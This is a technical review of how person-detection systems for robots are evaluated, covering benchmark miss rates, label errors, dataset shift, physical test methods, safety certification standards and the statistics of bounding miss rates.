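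Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, report plain miss rates at four thresholds. They ran eight detectors on images from 31 European cities, containing 194,909 pedestrians taller than 60 pixels. Four of the eight are listed here, including the best:

| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
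| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

At a threshold of zero, the software keeps every box the detector proposes, so the first column is little help in judging a usable robot. MGAN misses far more people than YOLOv12-X at 0.25 but fewer at 0.75, because a confidence score of 0.75 does not mean the same thing for the two networks. Cascade R-CNN's lead may be partly an artefact of its training. Its developers trained it on several large datasets before adapting it to pedestrians, and if those datasets included images from the same European collection, it had an advantage over the others.

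Suppose a robot's detector has a miss rate of 8%, about that of Cascade R-CNN at 0.5, and the robot encounters 100 people during an eight-hour shift, each in view for three seconds. At ten frames per second, that is 3,000 frames with a person in them, and the detector misses the person in about 240. If these misses are scattered across the 100 people, the robot still reacts to everyone, but if they are concentrated on the same few people, it never perceives eight of them. Not all eight would be hurt, but missing one person an hour is far too often to meet a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours.

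The benchmark score does not distinguish between the two cases, because it treats every image separately. False alarms are also a problem, because the shift has 288,000 frames. Even at 0.01 false alarms per frame, the strictest setting in the LAMR, the detector would produce 2,880 false alarms.

### Scoring nearby people separately

Feifel and colleagues propose sorting errors by type so that errors involving the people in most danger are no longer averaged in with the rest. They presented the idea at a workshop in Vienna in July 2022, and a copy from November 2025 contains the same study.

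Their method uses the pixel-level labels that exist for the CityPersons images, in which annotators have assigned every pixel to a person, a car, a wall and so on. If a person's own pixels fill less than 60% of their box, software checks whether objects, other people or both are hiding them. It then divides the clearly visible people into foreground and background by the distance a car needs for an emergency stop. At 30 km/h this is

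2 m margin + 4 m from rear axle to front + v² / (2 · μ · g) + v · t

where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient (0.3), g the acceleration due to gravity and t the processing time (0.4 seconds). Rounding up the last two terms gives 12 and 4 metres, for a total of 22. For a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second with a half-second reaction time, the last two terms would add up to only about 1.1 metres.

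Feifel and colleagues also sort false alarms into three types. Some boxes are centred on a real person but are the wrong size, others partly overlap a person, and the rest are called ghost detections. Ghost detections matter most because they can make a vehicle brake when nobody is there. The new score is a LAMR calculated separately for each category of people, and one version counts only ghost detections as false alarms.

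To test the scores, the team trained four types of network 11 times each. The 500 validation images contain 348 people in the foreground and 1,269 in the background. The averages over the 11 runs are:

| Network | LAMR, reasonable subset | LAMR, foreground | LAMR, foreground, only ghosts as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
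| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

BGC-HRNet-w32 is best by every measure. But FPN-ResNet-50 comes last on the usual score and second for nearby people, while MDLA-UP-34 falls from second to last in the final column. The confidence intervals for the foreground overlap considerably, so the new order is uncertain. The results do show that the usual score mainly reflects how well a detector finds small, distant pedestrians.

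The proposal also includes a rule for choosing the threshold, which is to use the highest one at which the detector still misses as few foreground pedestrians as it can. Seven of the 44 trained detectors could not find everyone in the foreground even at a threshold of 0.01. The worst miss rate was 0.29%, which is one person out of 348. Even the detector with the fewest ghosts produced 0.48 per image at its chosen threshold, or almost five per second at ten frames per second. Finding the last few people therefore meant accepting many ghosts, although a busy street offers more opportunities for them than a warehouse aisle, and many would be outside a robot's protective field.

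The foreground category contains only clearly visible people, so someone half hidden behind a parked van goes into an occlusion category, whether they are three metres away or 60. This matters for robots because near misses in aisles and at corners would often involve people who are close but partly hidden. A robot maker could fix this gap by applying the distance limit first and then reporting visible and hidden people within it separately. Distance alone also doesn't account for speed or direction, which the danger-weighted metrics include.

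### When the ground truth is wrong

All these scores are calculated as if annotators had marked everyone in the images. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 people and the annotators overlooked 20. The detector misses 10 of the 980 labelled people and 15 of the 20 unlabelled ones. The evaluator divides 10 by 980 and reports a miss rate of 1.0%. The true rate is 25 out of 1,000, or 2.5%.

The error is this large because the two groups differ. A person in dark clothes in a shadow is hard to see for the annotator and for the detector, so the overlooked people are likely to be the ones the detector misses too. In general, if u is the share of people without a label:

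true miss rate = (1 − u) · miss rate for labelled people + u · miss rate for unlabelled people

If the detector missed unlabelled people as often as labelled ones, the measured miss rate would be correct. If it detected every labelled person but missed every unlabelled one, its true miss rate would equal the fraction of people who are unlabelled. So without information about the unlabelled people, a test set in which 2% of people are unlabelled cannot support a claim that the detector misses fewer than 2% of people.

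Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured how complete the labels are in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. They took 1,497 of its images, which had 896 pedestrian labels, and asked several annotators to draw boxes around anyone not yet marked. Groups of 11 annotators then answered simple questions about each box, such as whether it showed a real human and what the person was doing. Disputed boxes went to more annotators. On average, each box in the final reference took 48 answers and about two minutes of work.

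Penquitt and colleagues found 206 errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels under strict conditions. They counted only people at least 25 pixels tall, outside the regions that KITTI excludes from scoring, whom annotators rated as very probably pedestrians. The original annotators had missed the pedestrian completely in 97 cases and drawn a box that did not fit in the other 109. The revised version of the paper gives the error rate as 18%, which is the number of errors divided by the sum of errors and original labels. Without these conditions the count rises to 862, or 49%, but much of this increase comes from tiny or doubtful figures that KITTI was never meant to include.

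The two types of labeling error can push a miss rate in opposite directions. If annotators overlook a person, a detector can miss that person without the miss being counted, as in the example above. If they draw a box inaccurately, a good detection can be counted as both a miss and a false alarm, which makes the detector look worse than it is. The 18% therefore doesn't show whether KITTI miss rates are too low or too high, or by how much.

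Checking labels by hand is slow, so developers use software that compares a detector's output with the labels and flags suspicious differences. Penquitt and colleagues tested this method on 330 label errors, including some in regions that KITTI excludes. The boxes proposed by YOLOX covered at most 186 errors, leaving 44% undiscovered, while those proposed by Cascade R-CNN covered 260, leaving 21%. Under looser conditions, up to 66% of the errors remained undiscovered.

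This approach is limited as a way to measure misses because the software can propose a missing label only where a detector has drawn a box. A better detector would reduce this problem but not remove it. In the example with 1,000 people, checking the labels with the detector under test could recover the five unlabelled people it found, but none of the 15 it missed. The corrected miss rate would be 10 out of 985, which is still 1.0%. To find the other 15, the evaluator needs a source of evidence that fails in different ways, such as another type of sensor, a different detector or a person who searches the whole image.

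Even a thorough search can miss some pedestrians. Penquitt and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 images from their own corrected reference and estimated that about 0.5% of pedestrians might still be missing from it. That is a very good result for a training set, but it would be too many missing pedestrians for a maker who wants to demonstrate that a robot has a miss rate of 0.1%.

### When the robot's surroundings differ from the test images

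Even with perfect labels, a benchmark score can be misleading if the images show the wrong people. Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a detector and the data it encounters in use. Sometimes only the mix of people changes, which can alter the overall miss rate if the detector misses some groups more often than others. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that YOLOv12-X missed people with straight, closed legs, who are mostly standing still, more often than people whose legs were apart or bent. At a threshold of 0.25, the gap was 12.1 percentage points. Since 38.9% of the pedestrians were in the first group and the overall miss rate was 18.9%, the rates for the two groups must have been about 26.3% and 14.2%.

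At a row of packing stations, 80% of people might be standing still. The same detector would then have an expected miss rate of 0.8 · 26.3% + 0.2 · 14.2%, or about 24%. An evaluator can make this correction for any site if the benchmark reports a miss rate for each group and somebody has counted how many people at the site belong to each group.

Reweighting does not work if the people or backgrounds a robot encounters look different from all those in the test images. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) examined this problem in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, using a dataset from the National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) at Carnegie Mellon University. They mounted cameras on a tractor in a Florida orange grove and on a pickup truck in a Pennsylvania apple orchard. The dataset has 76,662 labelled images of people standing, crouching, walking, climbing ladders or working among the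 branches. For safety, mannequins replaced people in scenes of someone falling or lying in front of the vehicle.

The detectors the team tested included RPN+BF, which then led the Caltech benchmark for urban pedestrians; MS-CNN, which led KITTI among methods with available code; and the team's own design, MFC. All three were trained on the orchard images. The score is the average detection rate, which is one minus the mean miss rate over five IoU thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 and nine false alarm rates from 0.001 to 0.1 per image. The team chose this range of false alarm rates, ten times stricter than the LAMR's, with automated vehicles in mind.

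| People in the test images | RPN+BF | MS-CNN | MFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical poses, including crouching | 48.8% | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Falling, lying or on a ladder | 14.0% | 19.1% | 41.1% |
| More than 70% visible | 52.1% | 60.7% | 67.3% |
| 30% to 70% visible | 31.8% | 40.9% | 47.2% |
| Less than 30% visible | 9.9% | 7.3% | 16.8% |

The two detectors from the urban benchmarks found people in typical poses at least three times as often as people who were falling, lying or on a ladder. A person on the ground may be unable to get out of the way, so this is the worst group to miss. MFC did much better, partly because it had separate templates for unusual body shapes.

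MFC's detection rate was also lower in an orchard it had not trained on, even though the two orchards look similar to a person. Among apple trees, the rate was 43.4% when MFC had trained only on oranges and 65.8% when it had trained on both. Among orange trees, it was 41.9% when MFC had trained only on apples and 59.1% when it had trained on both. Adding urban images from Caltech to the training data slightly lowered the overall score, from 59.4% to 57.0%.

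MFC's detection rate for unusual poses was 13.0% after training on oranges alone and 37.6% after training on apples alone. Unusual poses made up about one in 17 orange images and one in six apple images, so the detector trained on oranges may have needed more examples. However, judging by these proportions, most of the unusual test images also come from the apple orchard, which favours the detector trained there.

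These detection rates are from 2017, and newer detectors would probably do better. The dataset also shows only 11 people, so it is a better test of how poses and branches affect detection than of how body types or skin tones do. The result most likely to still hold is the direct comparison, in which leading scores on two urban benchmarks did not carry over to the orchard.

### Gaps between groups of people

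A low overall miss rate can hide a high one for a small group. The largest measured gap is for children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) found that detectors performed clearly worse on them. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with eight deep-learning detectors and four sets of street images. Two annotators labelled people by apparent age and gender. The miss rate was on average 20.14% higher for children than for adults, apparently in percentage points.

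Li and colleagues labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, so the gap between children and adults exists even among the people who should be easiest to detect. Part of the gap may be due to size, because a child covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance. If so, the gap would be smaller for a robot that only has to react to people a few metres away. The gap matters little for robots in factories closed to the public, but delivery robots and farm machinery do encounter children.

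The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found a gap of only 0.44% between people with darker and lighter skin, based on 3,513 labels from a single American dataset. The European datasets contained too few people with dark skin to test. Earlier work found larger differences. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a finding that precision was 2.8% lower for people with darker skin in poor light, and *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a study in which two older detectors identified light-skinned people correctly more often. The same paper suggests that newer networks may rely less on exposed skin because they process the whole person. A small average gap doesn't rule out a larger one under particular conditions. Li and colleagues measured an average gender gap of 1.19%, but at night the detectors missed women significantly more often than men.

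The main driving benchmarks cannot show whether detectors miss wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians. Liu and colleagues point out that KITTI, Waymo, Cityscapes, JAAD and nuScenes do not label people with mobility aids separately. Their own dataset does, in more than 28,000 images, but the people in it are students acting out scenes in a car park. Its scores also count it as an error when a detector finds a wheelchair user but assigns them to the wrong one of nine categories, even though a robot would stop for all nine. To measure the difference in missed detections, an evaluator would have to merge the categories and test a detector that had not been trained on these images.

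Posture and occlusion also produce gaps, and these are larger and more recently measured. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared miss rates for people with visible and hidden joints. Averaged over the eight detectors at a threshold of 0.25, hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A person behind a parked car is a typical case of lower-body occlusion, and a pallet or low shelf would have the same effect. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind. People who cross a vehicle's path are usually seen from the side.

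These gaps persisted among pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, so small figures in the distance do not explain them. Other factors might explain them, since people who stand still are often in groups and hide each other's legs. Crouching remains poorly measured because the NREC dataset counts it as a typical pose and the newer study's stance categories group anyone with a bent knee with people who are walking.

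### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks remain the easiest way to compare detectors fairly. Every detector is tested on the same images, so a large difference in scores cannot be due to one having an easier test. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of pedestrians and MGAN missed 41.9%, and no plausible number of label errors would reverse that order. Small differences are less reliable. Feifel and colleagues trained the MDLA-UP-34 network 11 times, and its best run had a LAMR of 9.6%, while the average was 10.5%. Given this variation, the difference of 0.1 percentage points between F2DNet and BGCNet is too small to show which detector is better.

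A developer can also use a benchmark to rule out unsuitable detectors before arranging staged tests with people and dummies. DetectNet, a popular ready-made detector, had an average detection rate of only 9.0% on the NREC images, even after training on them. Lowering its threshold further produced more false alarms without finding more people. Rejecting a detector is safest when it scores poorly on clearly visible people nearby, because a detector that struggles only with distant people, such as FPN-ResNet-50, can also have a mediocre overall score.

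Regression testing, which means rerunning a fixed test set after every software update, shows whether the new version misses people whom the old one found. A small YOLOv12 model that Khoshkdahan and colleagues retrained on pedestrians shows why this is necessary. The extra training lowered its miss rate at a threshold of zero from 5.9% to 3.4%, but raised it at a threshold of 0.25 from 19.8% to 22.9%, even though the gap for people with a hidden left ankle shrank from 32.7 to 20.9 percentage points. A developer who installed the new version and kept the threshold at 0.25 would have made the robot miss more people overall.

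A test set gradually becomes less reliable with repeated use. Feifel and colleagues kept the version of each network that scored best on the CityPersons validation images and then reported its score on the same images, which makes the result slightly too good. Pezzementi and colleagues avoided this by dividing the NREC data into training, tuning and final test sets. A robot maker can do the same with images from its own sites and keep the final test set away from the people who develop the detector.

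## Physical tests and safety certification of person detection

A benchmark tests software on recorded images, while a physical test places a person, a dummy or a standard object in front of the complete system. The result therefore also depends on the sensor, the lighting, the position estimate and the response time. Testers know where the target is without relying on annotators, but they can cover only a small number of people and situations.

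### Checking which parts of the floor are clear

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Shackleford and colleagues developed their measures, tested a detector against precise measurements of where people were. *Performance Evaluation Methods for Human Detection and Tracking Systems for Robotic Applications* (Shneier, Hong and colleagues, 2015) describes 34 experiments in a five-by-five-metre area. Fifteen people took part, wearing hard hats with receivers that located the centre of the head to within a few centimetres. They stood, walked or jogged, alone or in groups of up to five. Some experiments added cardboard boxes as obstacles, or a motorised sled pulling a box about the size of a person.

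The detector used a camera that measures depth as well as colour, and it relied on hand-designed image features rather than a deep network. Its developers had claimed 99% recall on the INRIA pedestrian benchmark. At NIST, it detected between 23% and 59% of people without obstacles and between 11% and 21% with them, depending on the type of experiment. A detection counted only if it was close enough to the person's true position, and the detector had large position errors that the team couldn't explain, so some of the people counted as missed may have been detected in the wrong place.

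A robot that detects a person but gets their position wrong may still drive into them, so the team also measured the false clear area, the part of the floor that somebody occupies but the system treats as free. Software draws a circle around each person's true position on a map, then erases the parts covered by the circles the detection system reported. The remainder is the false clear area. Drawing the reported circles and erasing the true ones gives the false occupied area, which the robot would avoid unnecessarily.

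Suppose a person takes up a circle with a radius of 30 centimetres, and the system draws a circle of the same size 20 centimetres to one side. The false clear area is then about 0.12 m². Increasing the radius of the system's circle to 50 centimetres would cover the person completely but leave 0.50 m² of false occupied area. If the robot takes half a second to react and the person may walk at 1.6 metres per second, the radius has to grow to 1.3 metres, and the circle covers more than 5 m².

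A system passes only if it has no false clear area at any moment of any test. Shneier and colleagues report that their system failed in 97 of 169 tests, although the numbers in their tables add up to 71 failures. The settings were lenient, with a radius of only 10 centimetres around each person, no allowance for reaction time and only the centre of the camera's view included. In one test, the system never detected a person who walked directly in front of the camera. The system passed all 50 tests with stationary people, but in many of them nobody was inside the part of the floor being evaluated.

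The rule is suitably strict, but passing would provide little evidence about performance in other situations. Shneier and colleagues call their experiments a bare minimum and recommend designing a fuller set for each application.

### A year of weather

Fog, dust and driving rain are hard to stage, so *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues, 2021) proposed testing sensors outdoors as these conditions occur naturally. The team built a test stand on a farm, where it can run day and night for a year. One motorised frame moves the sensors at 2 metres per second, the top speed of a driverless feed mixer that needed a way to detect people. A second frame moves a child-sized dummy at 2.3 metres per second. A weather station triggers a new series of tests when conditions change. Eight manufacturers supplied 15 sensor systems, including laser scanners, radar,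 ultrasonic sensors and two kinds of camera.

Every three milliseconds, the stand records the dummy's position relative to the sensor and whether the sensor detects it. The positions where the sensor detects the dummy are plotted on a map and form the Real Environment Detection Area (REDA). Overlaying the maps for different weather shows where a sensor works in all conditions. If a sensor fails to detect the dummy at some point inside its area, Meltebrink and colleagues rule it out for that type of weather unless a second sensor can cover that point.

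Their paper describes the stand and the method but contains no detection results. A later paper, *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* (2024), converts the maps into three scores:

- reliability = TP / (TP + FN)
- availability = TN / (TN + FP)
- usability = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Reliability is therefore the same as recall. True negatives can be counted here because every position of the dummy is either inside or outside the monitored area. The paper illustrates the scores with made-up values for a hypothetical sensor: 84.44% reliability, 90.96% availability and 88.67% usability.

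Usability is a poor guide to safety. The three example scores are consistent only if about 35% of the recorded positions are inside the monitored area. A sensor that missed the dummy in half of those positions but never raised a false alarm would still have a usability of 82%.

A sensor's delay does not lower its measured reliability. Before counting misses, the evaluator moves the edge of the monitored area inwards by s = v · t, where v is the speed at which the sensor and the dummy approach each other and t is the sensor's delay. At the test stand's highest closing speed of 4.3 metres per second, a delay of half a second shifts the edge by 2.15 metres, and failing to report the dummy within that strip doesn't count as a miss. This correction separates missed detections from late ones, but the machine's designer has to add the 2.15 metres to the stopping distance.

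The stand is fenced off and only the dummy moves inside it, so a year of data shows how weather affects the detection of one child dummy in one set of clothes. That data provides no evidence about other people or postures. Meltebrink and colleagues require further tests on the actual machine. According to the 2024 paper, standards would also have to define which score a sensor needs for each performance level.

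### From recorded images to live trials

A British project, the Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet), wrote a sequence of tests for farm robots in 2025. The first, *HRI: Off-line Detection and Tracking Tests* (2025), measures precision and recall on labelled sequences of recorded images, by default with an IoU threshold of 0.5. A robot must pass this test before it can take part in trials with people. Each project sets its own pass mark, and the procedure gives 90% for both precision and recall as an example.

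In ARRNet's *HRI: Live Detection Tests* (2025), the robot stands still in a setting such as a strawberry polytunnel. Testers place a standing dummy, a dummy on a trolley or an adult volunteer within range of the robot's sensors, and an observer notes whether the system reports them. The testers vary the distance, angle and lighting. Volunteers wear light, dark or high-visibility clothing, sometimes carry a box or tray, and may be partly hidden. The detection rate is the number of detections divided by the number of trials.

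A trial resembles an encounter between a robot and a person, so the detection rate per trial is easier to relate to safety than a score per frame. However, a late detection still counts as a success, and testers have to record the detection time and distance only if these are available. A separate test covers stopping and collision avoidance.

The test conditions leave out some important cases. The dummies are 1.6 to 1.8 metres tall, and all the volunteers are adults. Nobody has to crouch, although farm workers often do. The procedure specifies 100 to 1,000 lux for camera systems, but daylight in an open field often exceeds 10,000 lux. It also doesn't specify a minimum number of trials.

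### Children, crouching people and thin objects

Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues included some of these missing cases in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (September 2026), which evaluated three service robots: a library assistant, a park cleaner that picks up litter and a sweeper for a pedestrian underpass. They point out that industrial tests assume healthy adult workers who know the risks of their workplace. A park also has children and older people, who may not know what the robot does or may be unable to get out of its way.

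For the park robot, the team made four test objects:

| Object | Represented by | Height or length | Greatest width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing five-year-old | a cylinder on a tapered base | 100 cm | 12 cm |
| Squatting five-year-old | a cylinder | 50 cm | 30 cm |
| Hiking pole | a pipe | 125 cm | 2 cm |
| Leg of a charcoal grill | a chrome pipe | 55 cm | 1.1 cm |

Denim or a dark, low-reflective cloth covered the first three. The thin objects represent indirect dangers. A robot that fails to detect a hiking pole could trip the person holding it, and one that knocks over a grill could scatter hot embers.

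In tests on an artificial lawn in Stuttgart in November 2024, the robot's depth camera detected the objects in most cases but missed the grill leg. Memmesheimer and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran with each object, so the results do not provide a miss rate.

The robot's certified protection was a bumper, which reacts only on contact, and did not include the camera. The team therefore drove the robot into force-measuring devices at its normal speed of 0.3 metres per second. The robot moved faster under remote control, and its impact then exceeded the acceptable force. The underpass robot, which has a certified laser scanner, stopped in time for a black test cylinder and at the edge of a staircase. The library robot did not move, so there was little to test.

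The team did not repeat the safety tests when the robots moved into public spaces, reasoning that the robots had not changed. But according to the same paper, the robots were continuously developed and nobody systematically recorded their software versions. This would be a serious gap for a learned detector, which needs a regression test after every update.

### The objection to standard test objects

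A test object can replace a person only if it shares the properties the sensor responds to. For a laser scanner, these are mainly size and reflectivity. According to Memmesheimer and colleagues, IEC 61496-3 specifies cylinders and cones in black, white and a retroreflective material that sends light straight back to the scanner. The black finish reflects only 1.8% of the light, like black corduroy trousers. A scanner that detects the black cylinder should also detect someone in grey trousers, which reflect more light. ISO 3691-4 uses two dark cylinders to represent a standing and a lying person.

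This reasoning fails for a camera with a learned detector, because a network that recognises a cylinder may not recognise a person. Steen, Christiansen and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the problem in *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines*, using a draft of ISO 18497, the safety standard for automated farm machinery. The draft defined a barrel-shaped object that imitated the head and torso of a seated person. Steen and colleagues trained a network to find this object, using 437 images from five short phone videos. The system detected the barrel on every approach but did not detect the people in the same recordings. It detected the barrel at an average distance of 14.56 metres on 14 approaches in row crops, and at about six metres on eight approaches in a meadow, where grass hid much of the barrel.

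It is doubtful whether the system would have met the draft standard, which required a success rate of 99.99% without explaining how to measure it. Steen and colleagues used precision, which does not count misses, and reported 99.9% in the row crops. The system found the barrel in only 36.7% of the labelled frames, largely because the barrel was often too far away. Their main point does not depend on this figure, because no number of successful approaches to a barrel would reveal that the system ignores people.

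One response is to make the test object more lifelike. Steen and colleagues suggest mannequins in standing, sitting and lying positions that match the barrel in colour, material and temperature. Meltebrink and colleagues chose a dummy that is used to test emergency braking in cars and looks like a child of six or seven. Its standard clothing reflects 40% to 60% of near-infrared light, which would make it too easy for laser sensors to detect, so the team dressed it in black cotton that reflects less than 2%. They also cite measurements suggesting that its radar reflection is realistic. Such a dummy allows a fair comparison of different types of sensor, but a network can learn to recognise a particular dummy, just as it learned to recognise the barrel. Steen and colleagues concede that even a varied set of lifelike objects would not guarantee the detection of real people.

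ARRNet's sequence suggests that a better reply is to test recognition separately. Assessors can use objects and dummies to check whether the sensor's range, field of view and response time are adequate, and labelled images and volunteers to check whether the software recognises people. This works only if the developer has not trained the detector on the test images. ARRNet's images are in a public repository, so an assessor would also need a set that the developer has never had access to.

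The objection does not apply to sensors that react to anything large enough. Likewise, in the park test, a cylinder covered in denim is a reasonable substitute for a child if the robot stops because its camera measures something solid ahead, but not if the robot has to recognise a child before it stops.

### What the safety standards cover

Certification of a sensor usually involves several standards that deal with different causes of failure.

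IEC 61496 covers devices that detect people without contact, such as light curtains and laser scanners. Its first part sets general requirements, and other parts add requirements for particular technologies, such as the cylinders used to test laser scanners. The tests establish the device's detection capability, including the smallest object it must detect. The standard is intended mainly for indoor machines.

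ISO 13849 applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the controller to the brakes. The designer estimates how often each part will fail dangerously and adds up the rates. The performance level depends on this total and on the architecture, such as whether a second channel takes over after a fault or the system only tests itself at intervals.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, treats random hardware failures and design faults separately. For random failures, the manufacturer calculates a rate, the PFH. Design faults have no comparable rate, so the standard prescribes how carefully the manufacturer must specify, develop and test the product. The product then gets a systematic capability rating from SC 1 to SC 4, corresponding to the four safety integrity levels.

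The technical specification IEC TS 62998-1 covers sensors for which no product standard is sufficient, including many outdoor sensors. According to *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems*, the manufacturer must define the environmental influences relevant to the machine and test the sensor under them. The sensor then receives a performance class that corresponds to a safety level in other standards. The paper proposes the REDA scores as evidence for this assessment. Because the specification treats the processing software as part of the sensor, it comes closest to covering missed recognition.

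### Two certified sensors

In June 2026, the Norwegian company Sonair obtained a certificate for ADAR, an ultrasonic sensor that monitors a three-dimensional space around a robot. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) confirms that the device is suitable for safety functions up to SIL 2 and PL d. The certificate lists a systematic capability of SC 2 and a Category 2 architecture, which relies on regular self-tests.

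The certificate also defines the safety function, which is to detect whether "persons, body parts or hazardous objects larger than the device's detection capability" are in a protective zone and, if so, bring the machine into a safe state. The sensor does not have to distinguish people from objects, and missing something smaller than its detection capability does not count as a failure of the certified function.

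The Robot Report gives the sensor's PFH as less than 1.5 × 10^-7 per hour, or one dangerous failure in at least 6.7 million hours (about 760 years) of continuous operation. This bound is 15% of the upper limit for PL d. The limit applies to the whole safety function, so the controller and brakes have to share the remaining 85%. The figure covers dangerous hardware failures, such as a defective component that self-tests do not find in time. It is not the probability that the sensor will miss a person.

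The second, older example is a time-of-flight camera with PL c certification, which SICK announced in *safeVisionary2 3D ToF camera* (2022). This type of camera emits light and measures how long it takes to return, so it produces a map of distances and does not need to recognise a person by appearance. The claim to be first in *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* needs qualification, because SICK's camera was certified more than three years earlier, although at a lower level.

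PL c allows between 10^-6 and 3 × 10^-6 dangerous failures per hour, though the camera's own rate may be lower. Driverless trucks need PL d for detecting people, so the camera cannot be their only safeguard. The distributor Truserv, in *Safe 3D environment perception opens up new dimensions*, recommends the camera for detecting obstacles above the plane of a laser scanner and people leaning over a robot's work area. Truserv also says that two cameras together can reach PL d for detecting stairs. A second camera protects against the failure of the first, but two cameras of the same type may miss the same objects.

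### When all the hardware works

A learned detector can run on certified hardware without a single fault and still miss a person. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* explains why conventional functional safety does not cover this. Its measures prevent or control faults inside the machine, but a person approaching through dust is outside it. A simple sum shows how much this omission can matter:

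dangerous events per hour = PFH + n · m

Here n is the number of encounters per hour and m is the probability of a missed encounter. A robot that meets 100 people in an eight-hour shift has 12.5 encounters per hour. If it misses one person in 100,000, it has 1.25 × 10^-4 missed encounters per hour, or one every 8,000 hours. This rate is more than 800 times the PFH of Sonair's sensor. Even if only one missed encounter in a hundred caused an injury, missed recognition would still be a greater danger than hardware failure.

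To keep the total below 10^-6 per hour with a PFH of 1.5 × 10^-7, the robot could miss at most about one person in 15 million, even if its controller and brakes were perfect. A performance level is calculated from only the first term of the sum, so a label such as "PL d" on a camera system does not show that m is small. The buyer has to find out whether the certified function includes recognising people and what evidence supports it.

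Systematic capability does not fill the gap either, because it depends on checking software against a specification, and nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like in an image. Kurzidem and colleagues note that the training data take the place of that specification. They derived a clear requirement that a forceful collision between their robot arm and a worker must be improbable, but found it impossible to turn this into a definite performance requirement for the network.

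### Rules for learned safety functions

Road vehicles have the most specific rules. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning dangers that arise even when nothing has broken, for example when a perception system misinterprets a scene. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds a development process for machine learning in vehicles. Developers define safety requirements, collect data, choose and train a network, evaluate it and reduce its weaknesses, and they repeat these steps until they have enough evidence for a safety argument. Kurzidem and colleagues used this process for their factory detector because they found no equivalent for industrial machines.

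They list the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, among the documents relevant to their detector. But they conclude that the general machinery standards mainly require AI to be as safe as conventional software. These standards offer little guidance on which networks to use, how to reduce their errors or how to measure whether they are safe enough. The team considers ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI, the most promising document in preparation, but developers could not yet apply it when the team was writing.

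Sonair's certificate refers to the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the EU Machinery Regulation will replace in January 2027. As adopted in 2023, the regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. That description clearly fits software that continues to learn in use, but it is less clear whether it fits a detector whose network is fixed at release. In either case, the assessor would need a method for judging missed recognition, and the machinery standards do not yet provide one.

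## How many tests it takes to show that misses are rare

A test can put an upper limit on the probability that a robot with faultless hardware misses a person, which a performance level does not do. How low that limit is depends mainly on how many independent encounters the test includes.

### Tests without a miss

Suppose a robot misses the person in a fraction p of its encounters, and the encounters are independent. The probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the robot has a 37% chance of no misses in 100 encounters, so that result is weak evidence that p is below 1%. With 299 encounters, that chance falls to 5%.

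The upper confidence bound p_U is the highest miss probability that still has a chance α of producing a clean record:

(1 − p_U)^n = α

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p_U) = ln α. For small probabilities, ln(1 − p_U) is almost exactly −p_U, so

p_U ≈ −ln(α) / n

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln α is 2.996, so the bound after n encounters without a miss is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 99.99% it becomes 9.2. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 includes the same formula for deciding when to stop test drives, with a tolerable rate per unit of distance in place of p_U.

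The 95% is how often the test would fail a robot whose miss rate is exactly at the bound. It is not the probability that a robot that passes is good enough.

A thousand live trials of the kind ARRNet describes, all successful, would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the miss rate. A robot with ten encounters an hour could still miss one as often as every 33 hours.

### Tests in which misses occur

If the robot misses k people in n encounters, the bound is the miss probability at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of only α:

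Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · p_U^j · (1 − p_U)^(n − j) = α

With k = 0, this is the formula for a clean record. Every miss makes the test longer. The following numbers of encounters would show, at 95% confidence, that a robot misses no more than one person in 1,000:

| Misses during the test | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

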